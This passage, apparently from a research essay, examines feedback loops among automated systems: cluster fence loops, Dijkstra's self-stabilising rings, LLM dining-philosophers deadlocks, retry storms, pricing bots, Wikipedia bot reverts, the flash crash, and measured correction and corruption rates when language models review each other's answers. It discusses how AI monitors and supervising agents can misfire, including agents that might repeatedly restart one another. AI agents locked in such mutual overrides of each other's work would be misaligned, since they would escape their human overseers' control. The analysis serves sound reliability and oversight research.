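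Even a poor failure detector is enough for agreement if a majority of the processes keep running. Eventually, some working process must permanently suspect each crashed process, and at least one working process must be one that no other working process suspects. The detector may wrongly suspect every other working process forever. If it doesn't meet these conditions, the group may never decide, but it won't make inconsistent decisions. This works because a suspicion is only a hint, and a suspected process remains a full member of the group.

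An older system called Isis took the opposite approach and forced any suspected process to crash. This made every suspicion true after the fact, so the detector appeared perfect to the programs that used it. But each premature timeout removed a healthy process, and Chandra and Toueg note that too many such removals could shut down the whole system. Isis therefore needed long timeouts, more than ten seconds at the time. Chandra and Toueg could set theirs close to the average response time, because a mistake would cause only a delay.

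Designers of AI monitors face the same choice between treating a suspicion as a hint and acting on it at once. But their monitors will often suspect bad work rather than a crash, and that suspicion is harder to disprove. A late "alive" message proves that a process hadn't crashed, but an agent can reply even when its work is bad. Without an external check, the monitor may never get the evidence that would correct a mistaken suspicion.

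### The fence loop

Two-server clusters show what can happen when each machine can stop the other. Each server, or *node*, can run the same services on the same data. If the link between the nodes fails, neither can detect whether the other is still running. If both carried on, they could corrupt shared data or end up with two conflicting copies. To prevent this, a node that loses contact *fences* its peer, usually by rebooting it through a separate channel such as its power supply.

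LINBIT's *2-node Pacemaker Clusters*, a guide to a common cluster program, and Alteeve's *Fence Loop* describe how this safeguard can turn into a loop:

1. The link fails while both nodes are healthy.
2. Node 1 reacts first and reboots node 2.
3. Node 2 starts up and automatically launches its cluster software.
4. The link is still down, so node 2 gets no reply from node 1 and reboots it.
5. Node 1 starts up, gets no reply from node 2, and reboots it.

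The nodes keep rebooting each other in turn until the link returns or an administrator intervenes. Each reboot leads to exactly one more, so the loop gain is 1 and the loop neither grows nor fades. Fencing protects the data (safety), but the service keeps going down (a loss of liveness).

Heinz (2010), in *how do I avoid infinite reboot cycles*, reported such a loop to a mailing list for administrators. Heinz had pulled the network plugs on one server to test a two-server cluster. One of the servers rebooted, and not always the unplugged one. When it came back up, it rebooted the other, and "this goes on and on". The posted settings turned fencing on but made the software ignore the loss of a quorum, the majority a cluster normally needs before it acts. LINBIT's guide, updated in 2026, still warns against this combination, because a rebooted node then doesn't wait for its peer before fencing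 it.

Agents could get into the same loop if each could restart the other and each resumed supervising automatically after a restart. Like a restarted node, a language-model agent that starts with an empty context has no record of having just been through the same thing. If the agent can read a log of earlier restarts, it might recognise the pattern and call a person, which the cluster software in these examples doesn't do. But cluster nodes fence each other only when they stop hearing from each other, so repairing the link ends the loop. An agent might instead restart a peer because of something the peer did. If the peer then judged that restart to be misconduct, the two could keep restarting each other even while the connection worked.

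### Why identical machines can stay stuck

The fence loop alternates because one node reacts slightly earlier than the other. LINBIT also mentions a rarer case in which both nodes fence each other at the same time and both go down. This happens because two identical machines in identical situations do the same thing.

Edsger Dijkstra came across the general form of this problem while trying to build systems that repair themselves. His paper *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control* (1974) calls a system *self-stabilising* if, whatever state it starts in and whichever permitted move comes next each time, it reaches a legitimate state after a finite number of moves and stays in legitimate states from then on. This property would be very attractive for agents that supervise one another, because they could recover without anybody having to find out what went wrong.

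Dijkstra's example is a ring of machines in which exactly one machine at a time should have permission to act, and the permission should travel round the ring. Each machine can read only its neighbours' states. In a ring of three, machines 0, 1 and 2 each store a 0, 1 or 2. Machines 1 and 2 may act when their value differs from that of the machine before them, and they act by copying that value. Machine 0 may act when its value equals machine 2's, and it acts by adding one to its value, or returning to 0 if its value is 2.

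Suppose a fault leaves the values at 0, 1, 0. All three machines now have permission to act, which is the error the system should remove. If machine 0 moves first, the values become 1, 1, 0, and only machine 2 may act. It copies machine 1, which gives 1, 1, 1, and now only machine 0 may act. From then on, exactly one machine has permission at a time, and the permission passes around the ring. If machine 1 or machine 2 had moved first, that move would also have left only one machine with permission. Dijkstra's rule works for a ring of any size if each machine can store at least as many different values as there are machines.

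Machine 0 has to follow a different rule from the others. Dijkstra's earlier note, *Self-stabilization in spite of distributed control* (1973), shows why. Suppose four identical machines form a ring, and opposite machines start in the same state. One machine moves, and then the opposite machine, which is in the same situation as the first was, makes the same change. The ring is then symmetrical again. If moves always come in such pairs, then whenever one machine has permission after a complete pair, so does its opposite, and the ring can never settle on a single permission. The argument applies to any ring with a non-prime number of machines, and it assumes the machines are deterministic.

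Language models aren't deterministic in normal use, so one might expect them not to get stuck. Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested this with another of Dijkstra's problems, the dining philosophers. Five agents sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs the forks on both sides of it to eat. If every agent picks up the fork on its left, none can eat. The agents in each run were copies of the same model, acted simultaneously and couldn't talk to one another.

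The agents got stuck in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2, 55% with Claude Opus 4.5, 70% with Grok 4.1, 77% with Llama 4 Maverick and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that chose their moves at random got stuck in only 13%. With 20 to 30 runs per model, chance could explain the gap between GPT-5.2 and random choice, but not the gap between Gemini and random choice. Randomness in a language model's output therefore does not guarantee that agents will make different moves, probably because copies with the same prompt tend to prefer the same move. These models date from 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how current models behave. The measure is also strict, since a run counted as stuck if the agents reached a standstill at any step, even one they could have left by putting down a fork.

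Telling Gemini's even-numbered and odd-numbered agents to start with different forks reduced the rate from 90% to zero. Telling all of them to wait a turn or two at random did the same. Three rounds of discussion before each move also reduced it to zero, but a single round left it at 87%. Taking turns eliminated the problem for three of the five models, including Gemini. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of its turn-taking runs, mostly because its agents kept waiting until time ran out.

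Dijkstra's practical lesson that giving one agent a different rule can free a group of identical agents seems to carry over. His proof of self-repair does not, because it requires machines that follow their rules exactly and read their neighbours' states correctly. It also requires local rules that lead to the legitimate states, and these are much harder to design when the goal is a well-written notice than for three numbers in a ring.

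Repairs can themselves form a loop. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes robots that clear a deadlock by changing which robot waits for which. Sometimes this causes a second deadlock, and clearing that one restores the first.

### How retries and reviews multiply

Some loops create more work on each pass, unlike the failures described so far, which keep the amount of activity roughly constant. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its handbook on running large services, defines a cascading failure as one that grows over time through positive feedback. For example, when one copy of a service fails from overload, the remaining copies take over its work and become more likely to fail.

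Retries can multiply work even without a loop. Suppose a manager agent asks a lead agent for the start date of the new prices, the lead asks a worker, and the worker queries the billing system. Each of the three makes up to three attempts before it reports failure. If the billing system is down, the manager asks the lead three times, and the lead and the worker each make three attempts for every request they receive, so one question produces 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 queries. With n such layers, one question produces 3^n queries, or 243 for five layers.

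Nobody would notice this while the billing system is healthy. If each query fails independently with probability q, the three layers together send queries until one succeeds or 27 have failed, which takes (1 − q^27)/(1 − q) queries on average.

| Chance that a query fails | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average queries per question | 1.1 | 2 | 9.4 | 27 |

The extra load therefore arrives when the system at the bottom is least able to handle it. This arithmetic also applies to nested retries by agents, but agents may not stick to three attempts. Conventional software repeats the same call a fixed number of times. An agent may give up early, which reduces the load, or reword the request and treat it as a new task with three more attempts, which increases it.

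Mutual review can multiply work without any outage. Suppose each report of a problem goes to m reviewers, and each reviewer finds something to object to and files a new report with probability p. One report then leads to mp further reports on average, these lead to (mp)², and so on. While mp is below 1, the expected total, including the first report, is

1 + mp + (mp)² + … = 1/(1 − mp).

With three reviewers and a probability of 0.3, mp is 0.9 and the expected total is 10 reports, which require 30 reviews. The product mp is the loop gain, and the total is very sensitive to it near 1. Raising p from 0.3 to 0.32 increases the expected total from 10 to 25. Once mp reaches 1, the expected total is infinite.

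Individual chains vary widely around these averages. If the reviewers act independently, with m = 3 and p = 0.3, about a third of first reports lead to no further report, and the median total is only three. A few very long chains raise the average to ten. At p = 0.4 the expected total is infinite, but 56% of chains die out on their own. A designer who tries such a system a few times could easily conclude that it is stable.

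The formula for the average holds even when language models share errors, because it doesn't require reviewers to be independent. Shared errors mainly make the results more extreme, since the reviewers of one report tend to object together or stay silent together. The weak assumption is that p stays constant. If the agents become more suspicious as reports accumulate, p rises, and a loop that started below the threshold can cross it. If they run out of new things to object to, p falls and the chain ends. A designer would therefore have to measure p late in long exchanges as well as at the start.

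### Loops that outlive their trigger

Repairing the link ends a fence loop, but some loops continue after their original cause has gone. Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, call these *metastable failures* and draw their examples from years of operating large systems. A system runs normally in a vulnerable state until a trigger, such as a brief surge in demand, pushes it into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there. Brooker (2021), reviewing the paper, called it an important contribution but thought it overstated its novelty, because such problems are well known in control systems, health care and operations research. Metastable failures are also common in practice. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched public incident reports and studied 22 of them.

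*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a typical case, the retry storm. A server can handle 35 requests per step and normally receives 30. Clients repeat any unanswered request every four steps. Twenty overdue requests therefore add five retries per step, which uses up all the spare capacity. If a surge leaves more than 20 overdue, the server receives more than it can handle even after demand returns to 30. The backlog then grows, which adds more retries. The server also wastes a growing share of its time on retries of requests it has already answered.

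The less spare capacity the server has, the more easily a trigger can start this. If normal demand were 34 instead of 30, four overdue requests would use up the spare capacity. The server would look healthy until then, which is why *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes using mathematical models and simulators to find vulnerable conditions in advance.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace these failures to a circle of components, each of which would stabilize on its own but can destabilize the next. The server working through its queue and the clients retrying to get their answers are both behaving sensibly. The researchers prove that a metastable failure can't occur without such a circle. But a circle doesn't always lead to failure, because the outcome also depends on the order of actions. In the retry storm, serving new requests before retries would let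 the system recover without turning any customers away.

Another of their cases, from a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, is closer to supervision. A cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active. When a server missed its regular signal, the manager put it to sleep and woke a replacement. The failure began when several servers crashed:

1. The remaining servers had to share the work and became overloaded.
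2. Overloaded servers missed their signals, so the manager put them to sleep as well.
3. Sleep took effect at once, but waking a server took time, so even fewer servers were active in the meantime.
4. The replacements woke up to a full workload with too few peers, became overloaded and missed their own signals.

The number of active servers kept rising and falling, even after the crashed servers had recovered. The manager had treated slow servers as dead and acted on that suspicion at once, which is the mistake Chandra and Toueg warn about. Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that delays each sleep command for longer than a wake-up and a timeout combined. They proved that it recovers, assuming that overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. Delaying only the harmful action makes this loop stable, whereas late corrections made the loops in the control-theory models less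 stable.

A monitor that replaces slow agents could fail in the same way. Stopping an agent is instant, but its replacement has to read the task history before it can help, and meanwhile the other agents have more work and respond more slowly. Objections can also use up an agent's limited context. A writer whose context is full of old disputes has less room for the notice and may make mistakes that lead to new disputes. If so, correcting the original error wouldn't end the exchange, and somebody would have to clear the context.

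The proof that failures require a circle is harder to apply to language models. It assumes that only outside influences, not a component's own actions, can move the component further from its goal. A server working through a queue meets this condition, but a checker whose goal is to have no objections left may not, because it can reread an unchanged draft and find a new fault.

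## Evidence from older automated systems that reacted to one another

Programs much simpler than language models have formed feedback loops on public websites and exchanges, where outsiders could record what happened. These records show how such loops start and what stops them, although none of the programs could reason about what it was doing.

### The $23 million book

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook that had gone out of print. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes following the listing for more than a week and finding that each seller's price depended on the other's:

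1. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook.
2. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

Each cycle multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, which is the loop gain. At that rate, prices double every three days and grow tenfold in ten days. The table starts from $3,536,675.57, the price Eisen saw at bordeebook on the second day.

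| Daily cycles | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price in millions of dollars | 3.54 | 5.69 | 9.16 | 14.73 | 23.70 |

After eight cycles, the calculated price is within $50 of the $23,698,655.93 peak that Eisen recorded on 18 April, which is strong evidence that he had the rules right. Starting from an ordinary price of $135, the loop takes 51 days to pass $23 million.

Each rule makes sense on its own. profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered it, so it needed a margin. But with profnath's rule in place, any percentage margin above 0.17% makes the loop gain exceed 1. A fixed dollar margin would have been only somewhat safer. If bordeebook had always added $28.74, which is 27% of a normal price, the loop gain would have been 0.9983 and the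 prices would eventually have settled at around $17,000.

The rise ended on 19 April, when profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed. bordeebook's price then fell to $134.97, again 1.27 times profnath's, so its rule was evidently still running. If profnath had also kept its old rule, the climb would have started again.

This case resembles supervision only loosely, because neither seller was checking the other and neither program had an estimate of the right price. It is more like the two monitors that raise each other's concern, except that a price rose instead of a concern score. Used copies listed on the same web page for $35.54 offered an external check, but neither pricing rule used them.

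### Wikipedia's editing bots

Wikipedia's *bots* are programs that make routine edits, such as repairing links. They are closer to supervision because one bot can undo another's work. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) counted *reverts*, edits that restore an earlier version of an article, in 13 language editions over Wikipedia's first ten years. On average, each bot on the English edition reverted other bots 105 times, and each human editor reverted other humans 3 times. The researchers concluded that bots designed to cooperate can end up in continuous disagreement, and the press reported that Wikipedia's bots were at war.

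The figure of 105 mostly reflects how much bots edit. Reverts of other bots made up only 0.2% of bots' edits on the English edition, while the equivalent share for humans was 7.9%. Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledge that the higher count doesn't mean bots fight more than people. Their better evidence is that reverts between bots were more often mutual. Among pairs with at least one revert between them, 46% of bot pairs had reverts in both directions, compared with 9% of human pairs.

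Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, re-examined conflict between Wikipedia bots using data on seven language editions up to 2016. They found about 562,000 reverts between bots in articles. In 93.9% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on the same page. The median time between an edit and its reversal was 62 days, longer than would be expected if the bots were fighting.

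This is compatible with the 46%, because the two studies measured reciprocity differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues counted two bots as reciprocal if each had ever reverted the other anywhere on that edition. Two bots that each tidy thousands of pages may well revert each other without reacting to each other.

Most of the reverts were responses to people. For example, the page "Japan-United States relations", spelled with a hyphen, forwards readers to the main article, whose title has a longer dash. In February 2009, an editor put spaces around that dash, and a bot called Xqbot updated the forwarding page to match. Later that year, another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the page again. This counted as a revert because it restored the earlier text, but both bots were doing the same job with the same code.

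To sort the remaining reverts, Geiger and Halfaker searched the notes that bots attach to their edits for more than 60 patterns and checked samples by hand. Repairs to forwarding pages and to links between language editions made up 95.8% of the reverts in articles. The researchers estimate that about 0.5%, and at most 4%, were genuine conflict. Only 0.5% to 1% of bots' article edits reverted another bot, so the lower estimate of conflict amounts to one in every 20,000 to 40,000 article edits by bots.

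Tsvetkova and colleagues themselves reported that most of the disagreement involved bots handling language links, and they believed it had ended in 2013, when Wikipedia began moving those links to a central database. The dispute is therefore largely about whether such reverts count as conflict. Geiger and Halfaker have the better argument, because in most of these cases the bots were responding to a third party rather than to each other, and so formed no loop.

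Their estimate has weaknesses. It relies on the bots' notes, which can be wrong, and they investigated the English edition much more thoroughly than the others. Both researchers are long-standing Wikipedia contributors, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs the site. But they published their code and data, and even their upper bound of 4% largely undermines the claim that bots fought constantly.

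The claim that well-meant bots can get into loops does survive, because Geiger and Halfaker documented several. The fastest began in July 2016 and involved CyberBot II, which was supposed to add archived copies to footnotes with dead links:

1. Because of a bug, CyberBot II deleted part of a footnote instead.
2. AnomieBOT, whose job was to repair broken footnotes, put the missing part back.
3. CyberBot II processed the restored footnote and deleted the same part again.

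The two bots made 41 of these reverts in four days on the article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic, and they reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages. CyberBot II's note still described each deletion as the rescue of a source. The loop ended after several people alerted CyberBot II's developer, who switched the bot off and fixed the bug.

This is the closest of these cases to an AI monitor and its worker. AnomieBOT was in effect a monitor, and every one of its corrections was right, so a more accurate monitor would not have helped. The loop continued because AnomieBOT could repair the article but could not stop CyberBot II or report it to anyone.

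Another loop was so slow that it lasted from April 2010 to October 2012. Mathbot updated lists of mathematical topics every day and wrote some links in a needlessly long form. Every month or two, FrescoBot ran and shortened them, and Mathbot's next daily update put the long form back. Anyone who had read only a week of the log would probably have seen nothing wrong. Somebody eventually raised the problem on a discussion page, and the developer fixed it.

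Inconsistent instructions caused a third loop. In August 2009, Wikipedia's editors decided to rename the category "Super NES games", and an administrator set Cydebot to move the articles to the new name. But the administrator forgot to change the setting that made RussBot move them back. The bots kept reversing each other's moves until RussBot's developer noticed. A company could easily make the same mistake by updating a writer agent's prompt but not the checker's.

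These loops were rare on a site that supervised its bots. A committee had to approve each bot for a specific task, bots usually had to wait ten seconds between edits, and any administrator could block one that malfunctioned. The low rate of conflict is therefore a poor guide to what agents would do without such controls.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Taha Yasseri, one of the researchers behind the first study, points out in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* that Wikipedia's bots at least shared a goal, unlike the automated traders in a flash crash, which compete.

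On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. According to their report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. It used a program that aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

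The program's rule could form a loop with the *high-frequency traders*, firms whose computers buy and sell continuously and keep little for long:

1. The program sold contracts, and high-frequency traders bought many of them.
2. Once they held more than they wanted, they sold them on, often to one another.
3. These sales raised the trading volume.
4. The program sold faster, because it aimed for a fixed share of the volume.

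*Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that collected coverage of the regulators' findings, describes the fourth step explicitly. If each contract that the program sold changed hands k times within a minute, the program would sell another 0.09 × k contracts in response. The loop gain would pass 1, and the loop would run away, when k exceeded about 11.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the report's figures for 14 seconds shortly after 2:45 p.m., when high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. We can't determine k from these figures, because the traders were also dealing with other sellers. But volume was clearly a bad signal for the fund's program to follow, because it was enormous even as buyers were disappearing. By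 2:45:28, outstanding orders to buy had fallen below 1% of their level that morning.

At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders during the halt. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction, as it does every morning. Prices stabilised at once and had nearly returned to their earlier level by 3:08 p.m.

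The fund's program had sold only about 35,000 of its contracts before the pause. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program took 20 minutes to sell all 75,000, so it must have sold most of the rest while prices were recovering. This suggests that the pause worked by interrupting traders' reactions to one another and giving buyers time to arrive, rather than by stopping the original selling. However, this is a single event with nothing to compare it to, and prices had already fallen far enough to attract buyers, so they might have recovered without the pause.

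The pause did not protect other markets. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and funds went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades happened after the E-mini had begun to recover.

#### Disputes about the cause

Whether the fund's program caused the crash is much less certain than what happened around the pause. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit" and noted that bad economic news from Europe had unsettled markets all day. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never placed orders that would execute immediately, which would make it an unlikely cause of a sudden fall. But Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) studied the fund's trades in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* and, as Kirilenko and colleagues report, found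 that half of its orders were ones that would execute immediately.

Menkveld and Yueshen offer a different explanation. Normally, some traders buy the E-mini when it is cheap and sell equivalent shares elsewhere, which spreads selling pressure over several markets. They present suggestive evidence that this trading between markets broke down, so the fund had to find buyers in only one market. The US government later alleged that a single trader had also contributed by *spoofing*, or placing orders with the intent to cancel them, but economists dispute that too.

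Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, whose combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the fund's 75,000. The relationship between these traders' holdings and the price didn't change significantly as prices fell. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts while prices dropped further, but they always sold quickly. Slower intermediaries, however, behaved differently that afternoon.

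For anyone who tests agents, the most worrying finding about the crash is that the fast traders behaved much the same on 6 May as on an ordinary day. A test on an ordinary day would have shown that behaviour without the crash.

The traders were not supervising one another, so they only loosely resemble a writer and a checker. The fund's program is a more useful parallel because it adjusted its behaviour to a measurement that its own actions helped to raise. A monitor would make the same mistake if it treated the number of messages as a sign of progress and sent more messages in response.

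### What fixed rules can show about agents that reason

The programs in these loops applied the same rules however absurd the result became. profnath's program used the same factor at $20 million as at $100, and AnomieBOT made its last repair the same way as its first. Loops therefore don't require intelligence or malice, and several of these arose between programs that worked as their owners intended. AI agents can get into the same kind of loop if each responds to the other in a fixed way.

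A language model might well prevent the particular loops described here, because it could identify a $3 million textbook as a mistake, or check an article's history and find that the same footnote had already broken 40 times. But its responses are also harder to predict. Eisen could infer two pricing rules almost exactly from a few days of prices, whereas a model may answer the same message differently the next day, so its loop gain is harder to estimate from a log.

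These cases also provide little evidence of how often loops occur. The book and the crash became famous because their results were extreme, and people rarely write about a loop that fades after three rounds. Eisen thought the laboratory could not have happened upon the only price spiral of its kind. Only the Wikipedia studies counted ordinary interactions as well as failures.

Finally, none of these programs could persuade another. CyberBot II deleted the same text dozens of times without changing how AnomieBOT responded. A writer agent, however, may give up a correct date after a single objection, so these records contain no equivalent of a review's corruption rate.

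## Experiments in which one language model checks another's work

A language model that reviews another model's answer can correct a mistake or persuade the other model to abandon a correct answer. Researchers have measured how often each happens, and a mathematical model that uses only those two rates predicts much of how repeated review changes accuracy. When its predictions fail, the rates have usually changed between rounds.

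### The two-rate model

Suppose a writer agent has answered many questions, and a checker reviews every answer in every round. Let a(t) be the share of answers that are right after t rounds, c the correction rate and g the corruption rate. A share 1−g of the right answers survives the round, and a share c of the wrong answers becomes right:

a(t+1) = a(t) × (1−g) + (1−a(t)) × c

Accuracy, a, stops changing when review corrects as many answers as it spoils. If review corrects a fraction c of wrong answers and spoils a fraction g of right ones, this happens at a = c/(c+g). When c is 0.3 and g is 0.1, repeated review moves every writer's accuracy towards 75%.

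| Rounds of review | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong writer | 90% | 84% | 80% | 78% | 77% | 76% |
| Middling writer | 50% | 60% | 66% | 70% | 72% | 73% |
| Weak writer | 20% | 42% | 55% | 63% | 68% | 71% |

This checker is three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, yet it lowers the accuracy of the writer that began at 90%. For every 100 answers from that writer, the checker fixes 3 of the 10 wrong ones and spoils 9 of the 90 right ones, which reduces accuracy to 84%.

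Another round of checking raises accuracy only if c/g is greater than a/(1−a), where a is the writer's accuracy before the round, c is the share of wrong answers the checker corrects, and g is the share of right answers it spoils. That threshold is 3 at an accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. A checker that spoils more than one in 19 right answers will lower the accuracy of a writer that starts at 95%, even if it fixes every mistake.

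Each round multiplies the distance between the writer's accuracy and the settling point by 1−c−g. This is the same equation as for the notice with no delay, with c+g as the correction strength. If c+g is above 1, the multiplier is negative, so accuracy jumps back and forth across the settling point. For example, with c at 0.8 and g at 0.6, a writer that starts at 90% goes to 44%, 62% and 55% on the way to 57%.

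When corrections are made without delay, the swings can grow only if c + g exceeds 2, which is impossible because both are probabilities. Constant rates therefore can't produce a runaway decline. If accuracy rises for a while and then collapses, or drops well below the settling point and stays there, the rates must have worsened over the rounds.

Livelock appears in the model only as the case in which both rates are zero. The model also leaves out delay. Itkin at first reported that the instability caused by late verification disappears when agents answer factual questions, but later called those experiments inconclusive.

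Several researchers arrived at this model separately. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), derived the equation and the settling point for a language model that reviews its own answers. Reitich, in *Correction and Corruption* (2026), set out the two rates and the break-even rule for any step that changes an answer, including a step that uses a second language model. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), reached the same rule for repeated self-review.

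### Measured correction and corruption rates

Reitich gave 500 arithmetic problems to two open-weight models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral. Each model solved the problems alone and then solved them again after reading the other's worked solutions.

| | Llama 3.2 reads Mistral's solutions | Mistral reads Llama 3.2's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 83.8% | 34.6% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 32 of 81 (40%) | 263 of 327 (80%) |
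| Right answers corrupted | 114 of 419 (27%) | 10 of 173 (6%) |
| Accuracy after | 67.4% | 85.2% |

Llama 3.2 lost so many right answers that fixing all 81 wrong ones would not have made up for the loss. Neither model had to criticise the other's solution, so the exchange was closer to advice than to supervision. But a checker that sends its own solution along with its objections could easily have the same effect on a writer that is better at the task.

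Corruption rates can also be high when a model revises its own work. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them (8%) when working alone, and 100 (28%) when the prompt also contained material that Mistral had written about the task. Every program was correct at the start, so the experiment didn't test whether Mistral's material would help Llama repair broken ones.

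The rates can depend on the order of the text in a prompt. In another of Reitich's tests, Qwen 2.5 chose among four candidate answers to each of 200 school mathematics problems. The original answer came first, and Qwen kept it 79% of the time. After Reitich shuffled the candidates, Qwen kept the original only 28% of the time, but it still chose whichever candidate came first 67.5% of the time. The estimated corruption rate rose from 1.7% to 8.4%, so much of Qwen's apparent tendency to keep right answers had come from its preference for the first candidate. The correction rate also rose, from 26% to 35%.

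Both rates therefore depend on the combination of models, prompt and tasks, and anyone who changes one of these has to measure the rates again. This requires records of each answer before and after review, because overall accuracy doesn't show how many wrong answers were corrected and how many right ones were spoiled. For example, Jie Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its own work. As Reitich points out, only nine answers were wrong at the start, so GPT-4 must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right ones. Its correction rate could have been anything from zero to 100%.

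#### Models that review their own answers

Liu and Meng tested repeated self-review with seven models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points for o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, stayed level for o4-mini, and fell for GPT-5 and the other three. Only the models with a corruption rate below 0.5% avoided a loss. This threshold probably won't hold on other tasks, since the break-even point also depends on accuracy and on the correction rate, but it shows that even a low corruption rate can make an accurate model less accurate.

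A prompt that told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer first cut its corruption rate from 2% to zero and changed a 6.2-point loss in accuracy to a 0.2-point gain. This is good evidence that corruption caused the loss. But such a fix is limited, because preventing corruption left accuracy barely higher than where it started.

To improve results further, a reviewer has to fix mistakes, which is harder than noticing them. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that five models revised their wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones on an objective multiple-choice test, yet their accuracy barely changed. Even when the researchers told the models which answers were wrong, three of them fixed only 17%, 17% and 37% of those answers, while random new guesses would have fixed 33%. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2025), Li reports that every model tested did worse when given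 hints about where the error was.

Most of these models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the measured rates are out of date. The break-even rule still applies and is stricter for better models. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), which uses the same accounting, notes that this matters most for reasoning models that already answer most questions correctly.

#### Whether one round predicts the next

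Yang and colleagues measured both rates in one round of self-review and used them to predict accuracy in later rounds. Across eight models and eight sets of tasks, the predictions closely matched the measured accuracy over five rounds. Changing the starting accuracy did not change the final accuracy. When they supplied a perfect verifier, so that no right answer could be lost, accuracy approached 100%.

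This strongly supports the settling point, but the experiment suited the model unusually well. In each round, the language model saw only its latest answer, so it had no record of how many rounds had passed or what it had said before. Agents that work on a shared document normally have such a record.

Reitich tested a related assumption with a chain of two different steps. Mistral answered a problem, answered again after reading Llama 3.2's solution, and then passed its answer to Qwen 2.5, which could keep or replace it. If only the current answer's correctness matters, multiplying the rates for the two steps should give the rates for the whole chain. Within each batch of problems, the multiplied rates were off by about 2 to 6 percentage points on average, but by up to 13 for some groups of problems. Measuring each step separately therefore gives a reasonable first estimate of a chain's accuracy,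 but the whole chain still needs to be tested.

### A repair loop under stress

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, studied a loop in which a generator writes an answer, a verifier votes on it eight times, and a repairer rewrites it in response. The verifier has two error rates, the chance that it accepts a wrong answer and the chance that it rejects a right one. The repairer has a correction rate and a corruption rate. In most of the experiments, a single model with 3 to 8 billion parameters played all three roles.

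Most of the tests used stress settings, in which the researchers altered a number or condition in the repairer's copy of the problem, left the verifier's copy unchanged, and made the repairer's output more random. In one example, a person earned money for every 10 minutes of work, and the generator correctly answered $75. The verifier voted to accept this answer only four times out of eight. The repairer's copy had "17 minutes" instead, so the repairer changed the answer to $40, and the verifier accepted the new answer by six votes to two.

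The most striking result comes from 300 school mathematics problems from a test called GSM8K:

1. The generator had so little room to write that it cut off many solutions, and only 45% of its answers were right.
2. Two normal rounds of repair completed many of these solutions and raised accuracy to 87%.
3. From round three, the repairer received altered problems. By round six, accuracy had fallen to 12%.

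As a control, the researchers drew fresh answers with the same computing budget instead of rewriting old ones. Accuracy stayed between 47% and 85% and never collapsed, so the damage came from repeatedly rewriting the same answer. But the collapse began when the experimenters changed the problem. The run therefore shows that a loop can quickly undo earlier gains if its inputs go wrong partway through, not that a normal loop turns harmful after two rounds. The control also reached nearly the same peak as repair, so trying again may explain much of what looks like successful correction.

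#### What the two-rate model misses

A larger run of 500 problems used altered copies from the start. In its first round, the correction rate was 0.32 and the corruption rate was 0.786. Because these add up to more than 1, accuracy would fall below its settling point of 29% and then rise again if the rates stayed constant.

| Rounds of repair | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
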